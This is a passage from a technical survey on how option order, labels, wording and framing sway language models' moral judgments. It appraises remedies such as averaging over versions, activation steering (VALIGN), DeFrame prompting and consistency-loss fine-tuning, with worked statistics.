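GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its overall yes-no bias was only $-0.08$, too small for an ordinary check to flag. But with neutral labels its verdict attachment was 0.42, so it endorsed a course of action 42 percentage points more often when doing so meant giving the affirmative verdict. Averaging over balanced letters and positions would leave this bias fully intact if every version asked "do you approve?" Asking about approval and opposition equally often, and scoring each answer by the course of action it favors, cancels the bias.

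These results concern main effects on 18 dilemmas, and Huang's intervals are wide, such as 0.27 to 0.58 for Luna's attachment. The general finding is better supported, since all 23 configurations had at least one bias whose interval excluded zero. However, Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at maximum reasoning.

Huang also tried leaving out the answer options. The model wrote its decision in its own words, and another model recorded which course the first had chosen. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate ratings of how acceptable each course was. Free-text answers therefore look useful to include in an ensemble, at least when there are only two courses.

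### Longer lists and rating scales

Two options have only two orders, but five have 120 and seven have 5,040. Developers can usually avoid running them all. If position bias adds a fixed amount to an option's score that depends only on its position, they can rotate the list until each option has appeared in each position once. This takes $k$ versions for $k$ options, and the total bias is the same for every option.

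Many researchers use only two versions, the original order and its reverse. *Stance Drift* (2026), on how AI rewriting changes the message people send, calls it impractical to run every permutation and uses the reversed order as a check. Averaging the two orders cancels a bias that rises or falls steadily along the list, but not a bias towards the middle, since the middle option stays in the same place.

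Option labels need to be varied as well as option order. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that a label such as "A" often biases models more than the option's position does. It also cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same option slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 combinations of the prompt features removed the bias. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help. *GYROval* concludes that permuting options is the only remedy left for models that return only text. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) sets a careful example by presenting each pair of items in both orders equally often, with randomly drawn letters and four wordings of the instructions.

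With rating scales, researchers can also reverse what the numbers mean. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concern helping strangers at personal cost, known as impartial beneficence, and others concern harming a few people to save more, known as instrumental harm. The benchmark uses six versions of the instructions, including inverted ones in which 7 means strong disagreement.

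Inversion works because a bias towards large or small numbers shifts the answer in the same direction on both scales. Suppose the model's real rating is $r$ and it tends to answer $b$ points too high. On the normal scale it answers $r + b$. On the inverted scale it answers $(8 - r) + b$, which converts back to $r - b$. The average of the two is $r$.

Averaging the normal and inverted answers does not fully cancel the bias near the ends of the scale. With a rating of 1.5 and a bias of 1, the normal answer is 2.5. The inverted answer should be 7.5, but the scale stops at 7, which converts back to 1, so the average is 1.75 instead of 1.5. This matters for a benchmark on which many models rejected instrumental harm strongly. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.53, against 3.31 for a sample of the public. The error of 0.25 is modest compared with these gaps, and in this example it makes the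 model's rejection look weaker than it is.

Averaging also makes contradictory answers look moderate. Falcon-40B had a mean of 4.27 on impartial beneficence, close to "neither agree nor disagree", but its standard deviation was 2.76, and the largest possible on that scale is 3. The model was mostly switching between the two ends of the scale. Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 measurements for this reason, though they set the cut-off by looking at a histogram.

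Averaging over some changes of format makes little sense because the changes are so large. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote dilemmas with six possible actions, one for each of six moral values such as care, fairness and sanctity. They offered the actions one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together, with random order and wording. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from a list but agreed with it comparatively often when it was offered alone. The two answers can be compatible, because agreeing that an action is acceptable is different from ranking it above five alternatives. The formats therefore belong in separate ensembles under the rule for excluding versions that ask a different question.

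### Corrected scores and rankings

An ensemble can also be used to measure how consistent a model is once its biases have been removed. Zhou, Guo and colleagues did this with twelve models on the MoralChoice dilemmas in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They changed each question in three ways. Context Swap exchanges the two action texts and leaves the letters in place, Option Swap exchanges the letters and leaves the texts in place, and Full Swap exchanges the complete lines.

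The three swaps give very different scores for a biased model. On the ambiguous dilemmas, Llama-2-13B chose the same action 18.7% of the time under Context Swap, 10.7% under Option Swap and 90.0% under Full Swap, because it nearly always answered "B". Full Swap exchanges whole lines, so B still stands for the same action, and a model that ignores the question can look highly consistent.

Their method, tSMC, estimates a position bias $D_{pos}$ and a letter bias $D_{sel}$ from the gaps between the three scores and then adjusts each score before averaging:

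$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s} \tau_s \left(1 - \alpha D_s\right)$$

Here $\tau_s$ is the consistency under swap $s$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. $D_s$ is $D_{pos} + D_{sel}$ for Context Swap, $D_{sel} - D_{pos}$ for Option Swap, and $D_{pos} - D_{sel}$ for Full Swap. After the correction, the twelve models averaged 60.7% on ambiguous dilemmas and 84.8% on clear ones.

The correction contributes little to these figures, since averaging the raw scores of all models over the three swaps already gives 61.7% and 85.2%. The formula's signs also look wrong, because a letter bias raises the Full Swap score, as Zhou and colleagues explain, and the formula raises it further instead of lowering it. The average is also too high for models that ignore the question. A model that always answers "B" scores 0%, 0% and 100%, or a third overall. The gap between ambiguous and clear dilemmas is large enough to remain despite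 these problems, and it agrees with what Scherrer and colleagues found. The method changes only the score, so users of these models would still get the biased answers.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* uses both option orders to test whether models' moral choices are transitive, which is more demanding than agreement on single questions. If a model weighs moral principles, and it judges disloyalty worse than disobedience and disobedience worse than unfairness, it should judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. The researchers took seven principles, which make 21 pairs, and represented each by a one-sentence violation at each of six levels of severity, drawn from an existing collection that people had rated for wrongness. They asked five models which violation in a pair was worse, showing every pair in both orders. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from each model's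 predictions for its first token, the first piece of text it would write.

That gave 60 sets of 21 choices, one for each model, severity level and order. The choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 sets, but in only 8 did the model follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. Much of the inconsistency came from the order of presentation. Reversing the order alone changed the ranking or the pairs that violated it in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. At one severity level, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from the bottom in the other.

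The researchers then averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets. Four of the five models now had a clean ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, and in three of them the averaged ranking matched none of the sets it came from. Averaging can do the opposite as well. Take three principles, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and write $P_{xy}$ for the probability of judging $x$ worse than $y$:

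| | $P_{xy}$ | $P_{yz}$ | $P_{xz}$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | $x, y, z$ |
| Set 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | $y, z, x$ |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None: $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$, $z$ beats $x$ |

Averaging the two orders of a pair removes position bias because both are versions of one question. But the six severity levels contain different violations, such as setting traps for stray cats at one level and swerving to hit a squirrel at another, and a model may reasonably rank the principles differently across them. Most of the 12 sets were therefore different questions, so the tidy overall ranking is weak evidence about any of them.

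### How many paraphrases are enough

A researcher can test every order of a question's options, but not every possible rewording. Rewording also changes many models' answers more than reordering does. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) posed 1,730 dilemmas in two templates, each in both option orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both orders of one template 96.1% of the time, but in all four versions only 82.7% of the time. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 94.8% and 68.7%. Part of each drop is expected because four answers are less likely to all match than two. The paper reported each model's preferences only on dilemmas where the model chose the same action in all four versions, rather than averaging its answers, so the results leave out the cases where wording mattered.

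Because paraphrases are a sample, their average has a margin of error. Let $\theta$ be the average probability of an action over all the paraphrases that could have been in the sample, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that probability from one paraphrase to another. If the paraphrases are independent draws and the researcher can read each probability exactly, the average over $V$ of them has variance

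$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{V}$$

Four times as many paraphrases halve the standard error. If the researcher instead has to estimate each probability from $R$ replies, sampling noise adds a second term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{V} + \frac{\theta(1-\theta) - \sigma^2}{VR}$$

The second term depends only on the total number of calls, $VR$, whereas the first depends only on the number of paraphrases. So for a fixed number of calls, spreading them over as many paraphrases as possible is best. The table assumes an average probability of 0.58, a standard deviation of 0.15 between paraphrases, and 30 calls.

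| Paraphrases | Replies to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.098 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.090 |

The catch is the assumption of independence. One model usually writes all the paraphrases, from one original and under one set of instructions, so they share a tone, a length and a way of posing the question. Whatever effect these have on the answer is common to them all. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two paraphrases, adding up the variances and covariances gives

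$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{V^2}\left[V\sigma^2 + V(V-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{V}$$

The last term vanishes as $V$ grows, but $\rho\sigma^2$ does not depend on $V$. With a correlation of 0.3 and the same standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error falls from 0.150 for one paraphrase to 0.099 for five, 0.091 for ten and 0.084 for fifty. It cannot go below 0.082, so averaging over any number of such paraphrases reduces the error no more than averaging over $1/\rho$, or about 3.3, independent ones.

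For a close question, whether averaging works depends on how correlated the paraphrases' errors are. If the true average is 0.58 and errors follow a bell curve, a single paraphrase lands on the wrong side of 0.5 about 30% of the time. Averaging ten paraphrases cuts that to 5% if their errors are independent, but only to 19% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Using several paraphrasing models, human rewrites or different templates lowers the correlation by making the versions differ more, while an eleventh rewrite from the same prompt adds almost nothing. Averaging also requires that the paraphrases still ask the original question, because one that changes the question shifts the average.

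Recent evidence doesn't establish a single number of paraphrases that is enough. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* asked each question in its original wording and then added up to five paraphrases. New answers kept appearing with each addition, so five paraphrases did not exhaust the variation on those benchmark questions. The pattern was nearly the same when the paraphrases were added in reverse order.

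Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He models the error of an average score over $N$ questions, which in simplified form is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qv}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NVR}$$

The four variances come from differences between questions, general effects of a wording, effects of a wording on particular questions, and random noise. Adding wordings does not reduce the error from differences between questions, and adding questions does not reduce the error from general wording effects. In a safety benchmark where models judged other models' responses, using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats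 cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many. Wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance there and the choice of judge explained 43.8%, so most of the gain probably came from using more judges. On the MMLU exam questions, all wording effects combined explained 2.7% of the variance.

Wording's small share in Messing's results doesn't carry over to a single dilemma. In an average over many questions, a wording's effects on particular questions mostly cancel, because $\sigma_{qv}^2$ is divided by $N$ as well as $V$. A model can reverse its advice on a third of all dilemmas and still endorse the same share of actions overall. For a user with one dilemma, $N$ is 1, so the effects don't cancel across questions. A few wordings are therefore enough to survey a model's general leanings over many questions, but individual advice needs many wordings of the same question.

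Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance comes from. The pilot needs enough wordings to measure their spread. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated studies with three phrasings and found that their variance estimates were correct on average but varied widely from study to study. If three wordings have a standard deviation of 0.10 and errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.63. With the same standard deviation, ten wordings narrow the interval to between 0.07 and 0.18, and thirty, the number *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* used for each question, narrow it to between 0.08 and 0.13.

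Averaging takes more computation than using a single best wording, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests that such a wording is hard to find, at least for models that grade other models' work. The researchers sorted 50 prompts by six features of their wording and found that no feature consistently made different judges agree more. Even if one had, agreement between models would not show which wording best elicits a model's own view.

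### What it costs and what it leaves unchanged

Averaging over rewordings and option orders multiplies the number of model calls. The full MoralChoice survey takes 61,410 replies per model, and the Greatest Good Benchmark takes 5,940 (99 statements in six versions, each repeated ten times). Reading the answer probabilities directly requires far fewer calls. For example, the transitivity test needed only 252 readings per model. But this method doesn't work for models whose developers hide the probabilities, including Anthropic's Claude, and it measures the answer before the model has done any reasoning.

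A chat assistant that answers six versions of a question needs roughly six times the computation, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. The calls can run at the same time, so the user need not wait six times as long. The assistant would also have to recognise a moral question mid-conversation and identify the possible actions. Researchers skipped this step in the published experiments because they had already written the options.

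Averaging leaves the model unchanged, so a single direct query is as sensitive to order and phrasing as before. The averaged answer can still vary with the user's wording. If the assistant paraphrases what the user typed, two users who describe the same problem differently get different sets of paraphrases. The paraphrases in each set share an error that averaging does not remove, and that error differs between the two users. A fixed set of option orders avoids this problem, so order is the one type of framing that averaging can handle almost completely, provided the bias does not depend on content.

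## Instructions and activation steering at run time

Averaging over versions of a question multiplies the number of queries. Other remedies need only one query, or a few, and don't change the model's weights. A developer can tell the model to ignore how a question is presented, ask it to reason before it answers, or edit its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests all three on one benchmark.

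### The FRAGILE benchmark

The benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 decisions with two options each. Most (15,736) are conflicts between roles, such as between a job and a family obligation. The rest are 6,725 US Supreme Court cases, 1,156 moral dilemmas and 453 medical triage cases, in which the model chooses which patient to treat first. Every case also appears with its option labels swapped.

Language models rewrote the cases in three ways that were supposed to leave the facts alone:

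- **Value-tinted narration** retells the scenario so that it stresses a value such as security or care, without naming it.
- **Temporal slice** describes one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones.
- **Narrative vividness** puts one option in lively, physical language and leaves the other unchanged.

Hwang and colleagues asked the plain question, noted which option the model chose, and then always framed the other option favourably. The flip rate therefore estimates how often a one-sided presentation against the model's first answer overturns it. A random change of framing would probably flip fewer answers.

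They took the majority answer from ten replies to each version, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. For comparison, they measured flips under paraphrases, which they made by translating the text into another language and back. The table gives the flip rate for each framing, with the paraphrase rate in brackets.

| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
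| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |
| All three framings | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |

Value-tinted narration flips about twice as many answers as rewording does, and vividness flips no more than rewording. The mean flip rate across the three models is 27.6%. The 28.6% that the abstract calls the "average" is the figure for Llama alone.

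Some of these flips may be sensible. A model judge scored how well each rewrite kept the facts. The averages were high (4.4 to 4.9 out of 5), but a rewrite could pass with a 3, which allows one or two changes to peripheral details. Even a rewrite with full marks can change the question. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might" end human civilisation. The value-tinted version makes the disaster certain and the sacrifice the only action that will prevent it. Either change could reasonably justify a different answer, so the rule against altering the moral facts would exclude this version. Temporal framing, which flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage answers, has a similar problem in triage because "right now" can sound like medical information.

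### Instructions and reasoning prompts

Hwang and colleagues report that existing prompts made framing sensitivity much worse. Telling the model to evaluate the options objectively gave overall flip rates of 50.7% for Llama, 52.3% for Mistral and 53.1% for Qwen. Asking for reasoning first gave 58.3% for Qwen and, under value-tinted narration, 60.1% for Llama. Asking the model to consider the case in the third person gave 52.8% for Qwen.

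These flip rates are suspiciously close to 50%, the rate at which two unrelated coin tosses disagree. They also hardly depend on the framing, ranging from 46.2% to 55.1% across the three models and three framings. For Mistral under the vividness framing, the objectivity instruction raised the rate from 8.6% to 48.7%. If the instruction had made the models more sensitive to framing, the stronger framings should still have flipped more answers than the weaker ones.

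The comparison may be at fault, because the paper defines a flip as a difference between the plain and framed answers but does not make clear whether the model also received the prompt when it gave the plain answer. According to the paper's appendix, these prompts often shift the distribution of plain answers.

Suppose an instruction changes the model's plain answer on 45% of questions, and framing then flips only 10% of the answers given under that instruction. Compared with the original plain answers, the framed answers differ on

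$$0.55 \times 0.10 + 0.45 \times 0.90 = 0.46$$

of questions. The instruction would have made the model quite stable and would still score 46%.

If the researchers did compare each prompted model with its own plain answers, a rate of one half means that the two answers were almost unrelated. That would suggest that some prompts broke the models' ability to answer. The reasoning prompt is a likely candidate because it allowed at most 150 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, for both the rationale and the decision.

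In a second experiment in the same paper, Hwang and colleagues placed a general instruction to rely on one's values before the question, after it, or in the system prompt (the instructions a developer sends ahead of the conversation). In contrast to the first experiment, the instruction reduced flips for all three models when it was in the system prompt.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
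|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Before the question | 29.0% | 24.0% | 26.9% |
| After the question | 29.6% | 23.9% | 29.3% |
| In the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |

A one-line instruction can help, though it had a negligible effect on Mistral. Including examples in the prompt can reduce flips caused by option order.

There is little evidence that asking a model to reason first reduces framing effects, and longer deliberation did not help in the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. Reasoning can improve accuracy, depending on the instructions. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave six OpenAI models 100 moral scenarios with accepted answers. A prompt that set out four reasoning steps raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.8%, but accuracy was 53.4% when the same prompt also held the model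 to a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

This is a reason for caution about holding a model to one theory to make its judgments agree, though the same paper offers some support for the idea. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B changed their position in 68.3% of persuasion attempts when their reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88.3% when it had switched. That comparison used only 40 chains of reasoning, and a model that keeps to one theory unprompted may differ from one instructed to do so.

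### How VALIGN edits the activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token, or piece of text, as a list of numbers called a hidden state, and it computes its answer from the hidden state of the last token. Hwang and colleagues' method, VALIGN, combines a prompt with two edits to the last token's hidden state at a layer roughly two thirds of the way through the model.

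1. **Value anchor.** A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide its judgment.
2. **Value steering.** The researchers ask the model which criteria or values it uses when making decisions, and record the hidden state. They remove variation due to style and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector, $\hat{w}$, stands for the model's own values. VALIGN adds a multiple of it to the hidden state of every question.
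3. **Projection.** For each scenario, the researchers subtract the hidden state of the plain version from that of a framed one. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces these differences to four directions, $\hat{v}_1$ to $\hat{v}_4$. VALIGN removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along them.

With $h$ for the original hidden state and $\alpha$ for the steering strength, the edited state is

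$$h' = (h + \alpha\hat{w}) - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[(h + \alpha\hat{w})\cdot\hat{v}_i\right]\hat{v}_i$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the first rose with the urgency of the wording. The plain version of a prompt gives $(0.5, 2.0)$ and the urgent version gives $(3.0, 2.2)$. Removing the first direction leaves $(0, 2.0)$ and $(0, 2.2)$, so the later layers receive nearly the same input from both. This can also erase real urgency, because if one patient is bleeding heavily and another is not, part of that difference may lie along the same direction.

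Steering works differently, because it adds the same vector to both versions and so leaves the gap between them unchanged:

$$(h_{\text{framed}} + \alpha\hat{w}) - (h_{\text{plain}} + \alpha\hat{w}) = h_{\text{framed}} - h_{\text{plain}}$$

Any reduction in flips must come from how the later layers process the shifted states. Steering may move the answers under both framings away from even odds in the same direction, so that framing no longer changes which option the model prefers. The model would then be more consistent because it favors one option more strongly, whether or not that option is better.

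### What VALIGN achieved

VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. For Qwen, the system-prompt instruction alone reduced the rate to 22.0%, so the edits to the hidden state lowered it by less than one more percentage point.

Most of Qwen's gain came from flips with a small shift between the plain and framed answers. Hwang and colleagues count a shift as large if the L1 distance between the two answers is at least 0.3, which is 15 percentage points on a two-way choice by the formula in their main text, though their appendix describes it as 30. Flips with a small shift fell from 9.2% of Qwen's questions to 0.7%, while flips with a large shift fell only from 23.1% to 20.5%. Mistral's large-shift flips fell from 20.8% to 17.6%. Llama's fell to 9.8%, but the paper's tables give both 11.2% and 19.3% as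 the original rate, so the drop could be slight or about half.

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to show what each part contributes. Hwang and colleagues ran theirs only on Llama.

| Condition | Value-tinted | Temporal | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Without the value anchor | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
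| Without steering | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Without projection | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |

Steering helps a lot against value-tinted narration but not against temporal or vivid framings. Without projection, the method performs worse on those two framings than no mitigation. A value instruction in the system prompt reduced Llama's flips on both, so the harm probably comes from steering, and much of projection's effect is to undo it. A developer concerned only about urgent or vivid wording could leave steering out.

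Projection has not been shown to work on new framings. Hwang and colleagues built its four directions from short-term, long-term, vivid and deliberately flat rewrites, then tested it on temporal and vivid framings. They describe a held-out set of 400 scenarios, but only for choosing the layer, so some test scenarios may also have supplied the directions. Projection made no useful difference on value-tinted narration, the one family they left out of the directions (12.8% with it, 11.9% without). When they combined value-tinted narration with a temporal or vivid framing in the same case, VALIGN cut Llama's flips from about 30% to between 12.8% and 15.7%, but each pair still included a framing that had supplied the directions.

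There is more reason to expect the value anchor and steering to generalize, because neither uses framed examples directly. Their joint effect on value-tinted narration varied widely between models. With full VALIGN, the rate fell by 27.1 points for Llama, 14.7 for Qwen and 4.8 for Mistral.

The benchmark's design may also inflate VALIGN's results. The framings push against the untreated model's answer. If VALIGN changes the answer to the unframed question and the framings stay the same, they now support the new answer and are unlikely to overturn it. The paper does not say whether the researchers rebuilt the framings for the treated models.

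More consistent models were not always more accurate. On the role-conflict cases, which have accepted answers, VALIGN reduced Llama's accuracy by 4.9 to 14.3 points, depending on the framing, and raised Qwen's by 1.2 to 16.5 points. Mistral's accuracy under value-tinted narration fell by 18.8 points to 42.1%, which is worse than guessing between two options. On triage, accuracy rose for all three models, by 0.2 to 8.2 points.

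The paper's evidence on a larger model is hard to use. VALIGN reduced flips in Llama-3.1-70B from 86.1% to 38.2%, but noise alone cannot explain the 86.1% baseline, because it makes two answers to a binary question disagree at most half the time. The framings would have had to reverse nearly every answer, including under vividness, which hardly affected the smaller models. An error in matching answers to options seems more likely.

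Other steering experiments have also given different results in different models. Huang and colleagues built a vector from the difference between reasoning that kept to one ethical theory and reasoning that switched between theories. Adding it increased the accuracy advantage of consistent reasoning in Qwen2.5-72B from 2.8 to 4.0 points, but erased a 1.3-point advantage in Llama-3.3-70B. Only the steered runs used compressed weights, so compression may explain part of either change.

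### DeFrame

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, a paper in the Findings of ACL, use prompts alone but make the model look at the question from both sides. The method takes four calls:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite polarity, so that "Who was acting irrationally?" might become "Who was acting rationally?"
3. It writes a short guideline for answering both questions consistently and without bias.
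4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues work on social bias. Their main test, BBQ, describes a situation and asks a question that the text does not answer. In one item, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the model must say who was acting irrationally. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. A bias score, from −100 to 100, rises when a model's other answers follow stereotypes. The framing disparity is the difference between the scores on positively and negatively worded questions:

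$$FD = \text{Bias}(P^+) - \text{Bias}(P^-)$$

On disability questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9 under positive wording and 13.1 under negative wording, a disparity of −12.3. DeFrame reduced the size of the disparity on BBQ by 92% and the bias score by 93%, averaged over eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The success on BBQ is unlikely to carry over to value judgments. The guideline prompt instructs the model to answer "cannot determine" or "unknown" when evidence is insufficient, and Lim and colleagues tested only the ambiguous questions, where that is always the right answer. A model that replied "unknown" to everything would show no bias or disparity. The same reply to someone deciding whether to help a dying parent would be consistent but wouldn't help them decide.

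Framing disparity is also a less strict measure than a flip rate because it compares two averages. A model can change many individual answers between wordings and still score zero if the changes cancel out.

The ablation raises doubts about whether the opposite question is needed. On disability questions, asking Qwen2.5-7B to recheck its answer for bias, which takes two calls, reduced the disparity from −33.7 to 0.3, the same as the full method. But on gender questions, the recheck alone widened Gemma-3-4B's disparity from −6.7 to −11.7, and adding a guideline brought it to −0.6. The full method was more consistent across the four models in the ablation.

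Results were weaker when the model wrote free text. Lim and colleagues asked loaded questions such as "Why are females always so emotional?" and measured how often the reply was harmful. The average gap between positive and negative wordings fell from 2.8 to 1.1 percentage points, but Mistral's fell only from 3.3 to 2.9.

A third benchmark, of yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney, comes closest to value judgments. DeFrame generally reduced both bias and disparity on it, but the positive and negative versions of a question are not always equivalent. In one published example about a security clearance, the positive version mentions the applicant's "good character references", while the negative version mentions "poor" ones. If the model also writes a version that isn't equivalent in step 2, its guideline will be an attempt to reconcile two different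 questions.

### When to try these before training

A system-prompt instruction is worth trying first because it is easy to add and works on models whose weights the developer cannot see. Testing it requires four answers per question, one to the plain version and one to the framed version, both with and without the instruction. Comparing the two answers given with the instruction shows whether framing still matters. Comparing the two answers to the plain version shows how often the instruction changed the model's judgment. Hwang and colleagues may have mixed up these two effects in the comparison they reported for their prompts.

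A DeFrame-style revision suits questions where "there is not enough information" is often the correct answer, such as judgments about people from thin evidence. It takes four calls, so it uses about as much compute as asking a two-option question in both orders with two wordings. For most moral dilemmas, the average over those orders and wordings is easier to interpret, because averaging doesn't encourage the model to withdraw its answer.

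Activation steering requires open weights, a choice of layer and strength, and, for projection, pairs of framed and plain prompts. A team that has all this has most of what it needs for fine-tuning. However, the team can switch steering off for any query, whereas activation consistency training changes the weights. Steering is worth trying when the troublesome framings are few and known in advance, and when the team has questions with accepted answers to check for lost accuracy. Published results suggest it is unlikely to be enough for a product that needs flip rates below 10%, since the best of these methods still left rates of 13% to 21% on small models from 2024.

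## Training on matched versions of a question

Instructions and steering act on each query. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changes the weights, so the model gives a steadier answer to a single direct query. The methods in this section treat all versions of a question alike, whereas training against leading remarks uses the answer to the version without the remark as the target for the others.

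### Teaching one answer to every version

The simplest method is augmentation. A developer takes a question that already has an answer, writes more versions of it, and trains the model to give the same answer to all of them. The training loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$L_{\text{aug}} = -\sum_{v}\sum_{a} t(a)\,\ln p(a \mid v)$$

where $t(a)$ is the target probability of answer $a$. For a factual question, the correct answer has a target of 1 and the others have 0. For a value question, the target can be any probability. If the target for helping a dying parent to die is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the model chooses that action with probability 0.6 under every version.

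Many datasets record only one chosen answer, and training on it pushes the model towards certainty. Suppose a model chooses to assist with probability 0.8 in one version of a question and 0.4 in another. If "assist" is the only accepted answer, the losses for the two versions are 0.22 and 0.92 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), and their total reaches zero only when both probabilities reach 1. The model becomes consistent, but also certain of an answer it was unsure of in both versions.

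The training target also has to follow the content of the answer, so reordering the options or negating the proposal can change the letter or word the model should learn to give.

In one of the few experiments on opinions, Liu and colleagues used a form of augmentation, training on rewritten survey questions. The training carried over to new wordings much better than to new questions.

### The consistency loss

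A consistency loss needs no target, because it compares the model's answers to different versions with one another. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used one to train a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. If $p$ and $q$ are the answer distributions for two versions, their loss is the symmetric KL divergence:

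$$L_{\text{con}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right]$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaging both directions removes that dependence, so neither version of the question is treated as the standard for the other.

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 for the same action, the two directions are

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} = 0.335, \qquad 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} = 0.382$$

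and the loss is their average, about 0.36 nats. For two options, the formula simplifies to half the gap in probability times the gap in log-odds:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p - q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

with $p$ and $q$ now standing for the two probabilities of that action.

The loss can therefore be a poor guide to the flip rate. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 give a loss of 0.108 nats, while 0.55 and 0.46 give only 0.016, although the gap is 9 points in both cases and only the second pair changes the verdict. Training can lower the loss a great deal by making confident answers more consistent, while close questions flip as often as before.

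The loss is zero if both versions get 0.6, both get 1, or both get 0.5. It rewards agreement regardless of which answer the versions agree on.

### Why the loss collapses

This indifference allows shortcuts. The table starts from the same two probabilities and shows the effect of a crude change to the model's log-odds that teaches it nothing about wording.

| Change to every answer | Probabilities in the two versions | Consistency loss | Same verdict? |
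|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.36 | No |
| Add 3 to the log-odds | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Halve the log-odds | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.10 | No |

Adding 3 to the log-odds of every answer removes 86% of the loss, but changing the wording still shifts the log-odds as much as before. Halving the log-odds removes 73% of the loss, but the answer still flips between wordings. A network can learn either change more easily than it can learn which differences in wording to ignore, because the change is the same for every question.

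When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B on the consistency loss alone, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. This failure is called mode collapse. The model's accuracy fell to chance within the first pass through the training data.

Their remedy was to add an accuracy term. If $y$ is the correct answer, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{con}} - \lambda\left[\ln p(y) + \ln q(y)\right]$$

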